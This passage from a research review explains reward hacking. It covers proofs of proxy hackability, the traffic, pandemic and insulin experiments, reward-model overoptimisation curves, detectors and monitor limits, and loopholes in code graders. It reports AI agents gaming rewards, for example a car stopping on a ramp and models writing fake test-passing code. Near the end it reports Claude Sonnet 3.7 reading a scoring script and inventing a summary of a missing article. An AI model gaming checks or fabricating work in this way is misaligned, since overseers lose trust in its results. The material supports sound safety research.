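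*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this exception also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or tie them all, so it cannot tie only some of them. The paper also gives a more general proof of the main result, one that includes agents trained in a learned model of the world. On any set of policies with room for small steps, such a model must misrank some pair unless it ranks all the policies as the real world does or ties them all.

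A proof that some safe proxy exists also does not guarantee that the designer has written one. In the cleaning example, a proxy of 1 point per room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. A pair of reward functions can be hackable without leading to hacking in practice, because the definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely an agent is to find it. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, such as one that leads a dishwashing robot to solve climate change.

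### How optimisation can first help and then harm

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same geometry to explain why a proxy may work for a while. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. An agent that increases the proxy as steeply as possible moves straight through the interior until it reaches a face, then has to turn and follow the surface.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let x and y be nonnegative amounts of two activities, with the limit 2x + y ≤ 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y. Starting from zero, the agent raises both amounts equally until it reaches x = 1 and y = 1. From there it can raise the proxy only by giving up one unit of x for every two units of y gained, and it ends at x = 0 and y = 3. The proxy rises from 0 to 2 to 3, while the true reward rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

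Stopping when the true reward began to fall would have kept most of the benefit, since the best possible true reward is 1.5. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes a rule for stopping early.

### Measuring hacking from a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic proxy is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, so the definition cannot distinguish sensible proxies from absurd ones. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they already know. In the traffic task, for instance, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally.

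They therefore start from a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic task, the trained cars block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely but drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Average speed goes up, but the outcome is much worse than ordinary driving.

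The correlation gives little information about situations that the base policy rarely reaches, so Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence (χ²) to measure how far the trained policy departs from the base policy. For every state and action, they divide the trained policy's share of visits by the base policy's share and subtract 1, then average the results over the trained policy's visits. If the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time in some situation and the trained policy spends 20 per cent there, with the rest of their time divided in the same proportions, χ² is about 3.6.

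Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

A large gain in the proxy reward guarantees a gain in the true reward only if the trained policy has not moved too far from the base policy to achieve it. The bound requires that the trained policy never does anything the base policy never does.

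*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) sharpened this guarantee by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. The table compares the two guarantees for r = 0.8.

| χ² | Proxy gain | True gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | True gain guaranteed by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
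| 4 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 2.0 | −1.25 | −1.15 |

The third policy has the highest proxy gain and might still be much worse than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that penalizes departure from the proxy. They tested it in five tasks, three of them from Pan and colleagues' experiments. In the chatbot task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the true reward.

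| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

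The penalty prevented hacking in every task, but in the pandemic task it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each task, and a designer would not normally have the true reward to make that choice. The theory gives a penalty strength, but computing it requires r, and measuring r requires true rewards for at least some of the base policy's behaviour.

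The penalty has to cover the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it picks. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Chatbot developers usually penalise differences in word choice. Laidlaw and colleagues note that for a single reply this is equivalent to penalising differences in the situations reached, but that it will not be for models that use tools over many steps.

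In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result about limited optimisation. Under a mild condition, however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, there is a proxy within that limit for which an agent that optimises it gently enough does better, on average, than any policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward.

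### More tools and more things to check

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the omitted-attribute argument to language models that use tools. It adapts a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

A task in their model has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them, where K is less than N. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions. More effort on a dimension always improves it, but by less and less. The designer gives dimension i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each covered dimension a weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

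λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered dimension, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered one.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's aims it has absorbed.

Their first proposition is that an uncovered dimension never gets more effort than the designer would choose, and usually gets less, so total quality falls short of the best possible. The proposition does not quantify the shortfall. Suppose the designer gives four dimensions a weight of 1 each, and the evaluation covers only three of them, also with a weight of 1 each. Let effort total 8, let λ be 0.9, and let quality be the square root of effort. The agent then puts 0.03 units into the fourth dimension instead of 2, and total quality is 5.05 instead of 5.66. Even if the agent abandoned the fourth dimension completely, total quality would be only 13 per cent below the best possible.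 The loss is small because an abandoned dimension has a quality of zero here, whereas in the logarithmic example a neglected attribute could fall as far as its floor.

The second proposition concerns tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, namely whether the agent uses it properly, and that a fixed fraction α of all pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the output of one suits the other. With T tools this gives

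N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. If the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than that, the covered share K/N shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.2 and two checks per tool, the checks could cover everything for 10 tools, at most 34 per cent of the dimensions for 50 tools, and at most 4 per cent for 500.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about pairs. Wang and Huang defend it by pointing out that tools would be of little use together if none of them interacted. But each tool might interact with at most five others, however many tools there are. N would then grow only in proportion to T, and two or three more checks per tool could be enough. Wang and Huang also accept that N depends on how an analyst divides up quality.

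They then conclude that reward hacking becomes worse without limit as coverage shrinks. This does not follow from the first proposition, which shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. The next table extends the square-root example to a large number of equally important dimensions, again with λ = 0.9. In the middle column, each covered dimension keeps a reward weight of 1. In the last column, the total reward weight stays the same as coverage shrinks, so each covered dimension gets more of it.

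| Share of dimensions covered | Quality, as a share of the best possible, with fixed weights | Quality with concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 89% | 89% |
| 10% | 58% | 35% |
| 1% | 77% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% |

Wang and Huang's conclusion holds with concentrated weights, but with fixed weights quality recovers at very low coverage, because the evaluation affects so few dimensions that the agent mostly follows the aims it has absorbed. The outcome therefore depends on whether developers train just as hard on a narrow evaluation as on a broad one. They may well do so, but the axioms do not include this assumption.

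Wang and Huang derive the prediction that giving the same model more tools should make its work worse on the dimensions that the evaluation does not cover. A fair test would have to hold task difficulty constant, since a model with more tools also has more ways to make mistakes unrelated to gaps in the evaluation. They propose such a test but report no experiment.

They also define a distortion index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's, which should predict before training which dimensions will deteriorate. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software based on this idea that estimates how well an evaluation covers each dimension. Nadaf proposes testing the index by deliberately leaving one dimension out of a reward model, training a language model on that reward, and checking whether the index identifies the dimension that deteriorates, but this test has not yet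 been run.

### Does one score control only one dimension?

According to Wang and Huang, the counting argument still applies when one capable judge reads everything the agent did and returns a single score, because that score is one dimension of feedback and so K = 1 however sophisticated the judge is. They argue that an agent can improve the score in only one direction at a time, which leaves every other direction uncontrolled.

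If that were right, the true reward would fail as well. In their own model, the designer's objective is a single number, a weighted sum of all N dimensions. An agent trained on that number would divide its effort exactly as the designer wants.

The same holds in the budget example, where an agent that maximises the sum of all four logarithms will settle on 2, 2, 2 and 2. The single direction in which this score rises fastest involves all four attributes, and neglecting any of them lowers the score.

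The confusion arises because K has two meanings. In the first proposition, K is the number of dimensions that affect the evaluation. In the reply about the single judge, K is the number of outputs the evaluation has. These numbers can differ, because a single score can depend on a thousand dimensions. Reinforcement learning normally needs a single reward value, so a designer with twenty separate checks has to combine them before training.

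A single score gives the agent little information at a time. A score of 60 out of 100 does not show whether the facts or the layout were at fault. But training involves many attempts, and comparing their scores can show how much each attribute contributes. If the score is a weighted sum of four attributes, four suitably varied attempts are enough to work out all the weights.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a similar account, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They argue that training compresses rich human aims into a simple score, so that different behaviours score the same. In one of their examples, a valid proof and a fabricated argument score equally. This fault arises because the grader cannot tell the two apart, not because the score is a single number. The true reward in their notation is also a single number and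 gives some different outcomes the same value, but those ties are harmless because the designer doesn't mind which outcome occurs.

Wang and Huang measure the agent's shortfall with a single number that represents human values. Human values may not be reducible to one number, but if so, that would also undermine the proof.

### Where observations enter the proofs

In their theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the number of valued attributes with the number that the proxy includes. The agent in their model acts on the attributes directly, so the theorem does not depend on how many sensors the agent has.

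Skalse and colleagues' result concerns policies and holds even in tiny environments. Suppose there is only one state, so the agent has nothing to observe, and three actions. The true rewards for these actions are 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that picks the first action 40% of the time and the third action 60% of the time gets an average of 0.4 under both rewards. A policy that always picks the second action gets 0 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

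Observations could still matter by limiting which policies are available. An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to behave the same way in both, and a better sensor would let it treat them differently. The full set of stochastic policies contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, but this agent's restricted set does not, so the impossibility result does not apply to it directly. Skalse and colleagues leave open which proxies are safe for such an agent and how quickly they stop being safe as its sensors improve.

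Using more numbers to represent the same information changes neither r nor χ² in the bound, but it may make χ² harder to estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² from the output of a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of such estimates is crucial.

Marklund and colleagues define outcomes as histories of observations. They find that a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Here p is the chance that such an agent can bring about a particular outcome it aims for, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest and averaged over possible environments. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

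Suppose that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, that anything below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, and that maximising an unrelated reward typically yields about 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person who compares two clips provides at most one bit, so the proxy needs more than 2 million comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 for each Atari game. For an agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues expect D to be far larger, and the proxy to need too many bits to collect in practice.

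Extra detail in the observation can raise this requirement only if it separates outcomes that the designer values differently. Suppose every history gains one random pixel, black or white with equal chance, that the designer doesn't care about. Each outcome splits into two versions that are half as likely, so p halves and the formula gives twice as many bits. But the formula assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another, and here the two versions always have the same reward. Marklund and colleagues' second theorem handles this by grouping outcomes of equal value and using the chance of reaching the group, so the random pixel doesn't change the requirement.

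## 2022: the first controlled experiments on capability

In 2022 two groups tested whether more capable agents go further wrong in practice than less capable ones when given a faulty reward. A proof can show that such a reward misleads a perfect optimiser, but it doesn't answer this question. Each group trained agents of different capability on the same faulty reward and recorded a second score that the agents never received. Pan and colleagues used hand-written rewards in simulated control tasks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models with rewards that a network had learned from comparisons.

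### Nine faulty rewards in four environments

In the traffic environment, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. It observes the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets its cars' acceleration. In the pandemic environment, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent receives test results every day and can tighten, loosen or maintain restrictions, which have five levels. In the insulin environment, it chooses a dose every five minutes using the patient's glucose readings and doses from the last four hours. The fourth environment is River Raid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and receives the raw pixels as input.

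Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards across these environments, covering misweighting, ontological and scope errors. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, and the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
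| Traffic | Charges too little for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Charges too little for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Charges too little for jerky movement | Misweighting | No | No |
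| River Raid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led agents to a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological ones. But the researchers constructed the proxies and chose how large to make each error, so these counts don't estimate how often real rewards fail.

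### The car that stopped on the ramp

The clearest phase transition occurred in a task where the agent controls a car merging from a ramp onto a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, and the proxy rewarded a high average speed across all cars. When the agent's car merges, the cars behind it have to slow down a little. If it stops on the ramp instead, its own speed is zero, but the other cars keep moving fast, so the average stays high.

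Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and the agent drives the twentieth.

| | Agent merges | Agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the other 19 cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the agent's car | 27 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (the proxy) | 27 m/s | 28.5 m/s |
| Average time to travel 1 km, counting ten minutes for a stopped car | 37 s | 62 s |

In this example, each car counts for only a twentieth of the average speed. Stopping on the ramp therefore earns more proxy reward than merging whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than 5 per cent, even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

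Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop. Even a tiny network could carry out this exploit, since it only has to output constant braking. Pan and colleagues' example of acceptable driving on this task came from a network with just four hidden units. So the extra size probably helped training find the exploit, though the experiment doesn't show how.

The suddenness is easier to understand. A car that creeps down the ramp and merges late slows both the highway traffic and itself. An agent that merges well therefore gains nothing by moving partway towards stopping, and training tends to end at one behaviour or the other. Testing only the small networks would have given little warning of the change. Pan and colleagues concluded that developers can't ensure safety by extrapolating trends from smaller models. They ran each policy several times to estimate its reward,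 but this doesn't show how far the threshold would move if they trained the same networks again.

### Disputed cases: restrictions and insulin

In the pandemic environment, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive care numbers and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on public health and the economy. The true reward also includes a term for political cost, which is high when a government imposes rules while hospitals still have few patients. Some people would prefer the larger network's policy anyway, so whether it counts as a failure depends on how much weight that term deserves.

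The insulin case is even more debatable. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At those prices, the larger network's treatment cost more overall.

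Laidlaw and colleagues reused this environment but swapped the two roles, making health the true reward and a measure that prioritises insulin cost the proxy. In their version, the agent that saves on insulin is misaligned. Both versions show that optimising one measure can damage another, but in the 2022 version the "misaligned" agent kept the patient safer.

### Training time, finer actions and better observations

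Network size is only one kind of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied three others, each in a single environment.

They varied training time in River Raid, using the proxy that penalizes jerky movement too lightly. At first the proxy and true rewards rose together, but with further training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. The same proxy did no harm in the table, but the table rests mainly on comparisons between networks of different sizes, whereas this result comes from training for different lengths of time. If both kinds of evidence count, six of the nine proxies did harm under some increase in capability. The paper uses "optimization power" to cover both network size and training time, but here they had different effects.

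In the traffic environment, the researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. Smaller steps let the agent control its cars more precisely. As the steps got smaller, the true reward fell, but the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

The researchers varied the accuracy of observations only in the pandemic environment, where they randomly tested a larger share of the population so that the daily results better reflected the true number of infections. The true reward fell slightly, and the proxy reward showed no clear change. Better information may have let the agent act before the public could see a reason for restrictions, which would raise the political cost. But the proxy reward should have risen if the agent had become better at exploiting it, so the result is only weak evidence that more accurate observations make reward hacking worse.

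The experiment changed the accuracy of the inputs, not their number, so it provides no evidence about larger observations. Comparing the environments doesn't support an effect of observation size either. The agent receives at most a few hundred numbers in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, and all three had harmful proxies. River Raid has by far the largest observation, and larger networks did no harm there under either proxy.

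Larger River Raid networks trained on the proxy that penalised shooting flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game score also rose. Some agents gamed the proxy through a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive indefinitely without shooting, but gaming in this pixel-based game did not get worse overall as networks grew. The environments differed in their tasks and training algorithms as well as in whether they used pixels, so comparing them can't show whether pixels prevent or cause hacking.

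### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Pan and colleagues tested whether these failures occurred only because the proxies were absurd. They ran each policy 30 times and measured the correlation between its proxy and true rewards, using a policy from the first 1 per cent of training and the policy with the highest proxy reward. Most correlations were clearly positive, even in cases of reward hacking, although they were lower after training. Only average speed at the merge had a negative correlation with the true reward.

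This negative correlation is compatible with the positive one that Laidlaw and colleagues found in simulated human driving, because the correlation depends on the policy doing the driving.

A correlation measured on one policy can also mislead because it compares that policy's good runs with its bad runs, whereas training chooses between policies. A proxy may score a merging car's good runs above its bad ones and still score the stopped car higher than the merging car.

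### Later experiments with the same environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their training settings to make sure that hacking would occur in these environments, so the hacking they recorded doesn't show whether larger networks hack more. Liu and colleagues used the environments to test training against their worst-case reward, and this training gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. Neither study repeated the comparison of network sizes.

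*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested optimisation more broadly by varying how strongly a planner pursued a proxy in small grids, trees and random environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, a pattern the paper calls "common (albeit not universal)". The proxies were random mixtures of two reward functions, so the figure doesn't measure how often rewards designed by people fail. Abrupt changes have also been reported outside control tasks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a scale threshold for hacking in a coding environment for language models.

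### Detecting a bad policy from its actions

If the true reward can collapse without warning and nobody can measure it while the system is in use, another way to detect problematic policies would be useful. Pan and colleagues created a benchmark for such detectors, called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

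The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. They measure the difference using Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger distance, both standard measures. A detector's score is either the average or the range of these distances over the run. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

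| Task and error | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

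Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The samples are also tiny. The pandemic task has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which make 42 pairs, so a score of 88.1 per cent means the detector ordered 37 pairs correctly. The range may work better on this task because the two kinds of policy differ mainly on the few days when one of them tightens restrictions early, and averaging over the whole run would hide that difference.

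These detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so a much better policy would also look unusual. They may also miss a policy whose actions each differ only slightly but add up to a bad outcome. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only differences in actions during training, no penalty strength produced a policy better than the starting one in the pandemic and insulin environments.

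Pan and colleagues suggested using detectors in training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warned that the agent would then optimise against the detector. In a survey, Wang and colleagues judged anomaly detection based on simple states and visit frequencies to be insufficient for large language models, whose exploits can depend on the meaning of what they write.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on monitors that use only the training record, meaning the prompts, answers, rewards and updates to the model. Suppose the grader accepted an answer that, based on the record, could be either correct or a hack. Training is the same in both cases because it depends on the grader's reward, not on whether the answer is correct. The monitor therefore receives the same record and must make the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The proof doesn't rule out detectors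 like those in Polynomaly, which use a trusted policy that people have checked, because that policy is information from outside the record.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao and colleagues studied reward models trained on comparisons of a language model's answers. Measuring the true reward throughout training would have required too many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. For each pair of answers, they labelled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the better answer. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

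The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generated n answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score, which left the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to train the language model.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, and average this over the answers the optimised system gives. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is approximately

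log n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The number α mostly sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Here is the best-of-n formula with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

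| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With these values, the gain would not return to zero until n reached about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it remained accurate when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

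Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. A given divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each additional proxy point then brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

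The experiment also cannot detect errors in human judgement that the gold model reproduces. If people approve of something that only looks right, as they did with the robot hand in front of the camera, a reward model that matches their judgements will give it a high score too. The experiment measures only the further loss from replacing the gold model with a proxy.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

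Larger proxy models were more robust. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same. In the example above, halving β to 0.1 would double the best achievable gain, from 1.25 to 2.5.

More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons brought a substantial benefit, but repeating the same comparisons four times brought none.

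The researchers tested the effect of policy size with only two policies, of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. They had expected it to exploit the proxy sooner, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* cited this finding to support its choice of policy.

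This differs from the traffic result, where larger networks did worse. Pan and colleagues varied the size of networks that had to discover a driving policy, whereas Gao and colleagues started from language models that could already write good answers. A larger language model may start with better answers without being any more likely to find faults in the reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the two model sizes they compared are too few to establish a rule. They also used the same kind of text prompts throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of observation size.

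### Later tests of the curves

The rise and fall has appeared in other settings, but its shape varies. Some methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the logarithmic formula from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't clearly favour the logarithmic formula.

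*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) repeated best-of-n sampling with two gold models. With one, the gold reward hardly fell, and with the other it clearly declined for nearly every proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found more hacking when the proxy had learned from noisy labels or fewer examples. In some of its runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly at larger sample counts, which neither formula would predict.

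Several proxies together can be safer than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in the same kind of gold-model experiment and found that ensembles helped reduce overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the irregular effect of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent.

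In their explanation, optimisation is like picking the best of many random draws. The highest of M independent draws from a normal distribution grows roughly with √(2 log M), so each further improvement requires far more draws. Under this theory, the policy's divergence should also grow in step with log M, since going further mostly exploits errors in the proxy. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation against 99.2 per cent. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

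The finding on policy size has held up less well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. When the judge answered immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450.

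The difference in units doesn't explain the disagreement with the 2022 result. Gao and colleagues reported that their larger policy had moved less far after the same number of steps, so it would not have peaked earlier when measured in steps either. But the later experiment used another training method and another kind of reward model, and its error estimates don't include the variation between repeated training runs of the same model. The early peak with the reasoning judge may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the size of the writer.

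## Test suites and answer checkers as rewards for language and image models

Learned rewards go wrong partly because they rely on a network's estimate of what people want. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace that estimate with a few lines of code that compare a final answer with the known one, or run a program and count the tests it passes. A program that scores a model's output in this way is called a grader. When its score serves as the reward, the reward is again written by hand, like the arrow points in the boat race. Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they use it to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

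An agent may now receive a photograph, a folder of files or the source code of an entire operating system, but the grader still checks only a few features of the result.

### Two graders and their loopholes

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each attempt earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed a check.

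The check had a deliberate loophole, which differed between two versions. In one version, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the model's code but didn't show that function. The model could write the function itself, and the grader would accept the result. In the other version, code also passed if it gave the right output for the examples printed in the problem, so a program that only returned those outputs could pass. The second loophole resembles a scope error, because the grader checks too few inputs.

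A real solution and a fake one both earn 3.5 points, just as lapping and shuttling earned the same in the boat race. Which one the model learns depends on what it tries and how strongly training reinforces it. Most of the training experiments below used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt then receives an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

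and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The table works this out for 16 attempts at a hard problem and at an easy one, assuming that all the code compiles.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 0 | 12 |
| Fake solutions | 1 | 1 |
| Failures | 15 | 3 |
| Advantage of the fake solution | 3.87 | 0.48 |

The same trick gets about eight times as much reinforcement on the hard problem, where it has no honest competition.

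A grader for image models can be just as simple. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous requests. Their "outcome-only" reward detected refusals by searching the reply for phrases such as "I cannot".

| Request | Reply refuses | Reply does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |
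| Dangerous | 3 | −3 |

The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word and added 0.1 for replies of more than five words. It used a label for whether the request was dangerous, but did not use the image or check whether an answer was right. For a harmless request, any six-word reply that doesn't refuse therefore gets 1.54 points, while a careful 100-word answer gets 0.60.

The reward also favours refusing when in doubt. If a request has a probability p of being dangerous, refusing earns on average 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5 points, and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever p is above one third. For ambiguous requests, which Yao and colleagues included in some of their training, a refusal earned 2 points and an answer only 0.5.

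### When the environment contains the answer

A coding agent, unlike an Atari agent, may be able to access the code that computes its reward. It can usually run commands on a computer, and that computer may also hold the tests, the scoring script or the solution.

In one setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model had to complete tasks described in separate files, but the file that should have contained an article to summarise was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

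Code repositories can contain the answers to training tasks because developers make the tasks from bugs that have already been fixed. They return the project to its state before the fix and use tests that fail without the fix and pass with it. But version-control software keeps the later versions of the project, so the correct fix is still on the disk unless the developers remove it. Other copies may exist among the installed packages or on the internet, so developers have more places to check when the environment includes more software or internet access.

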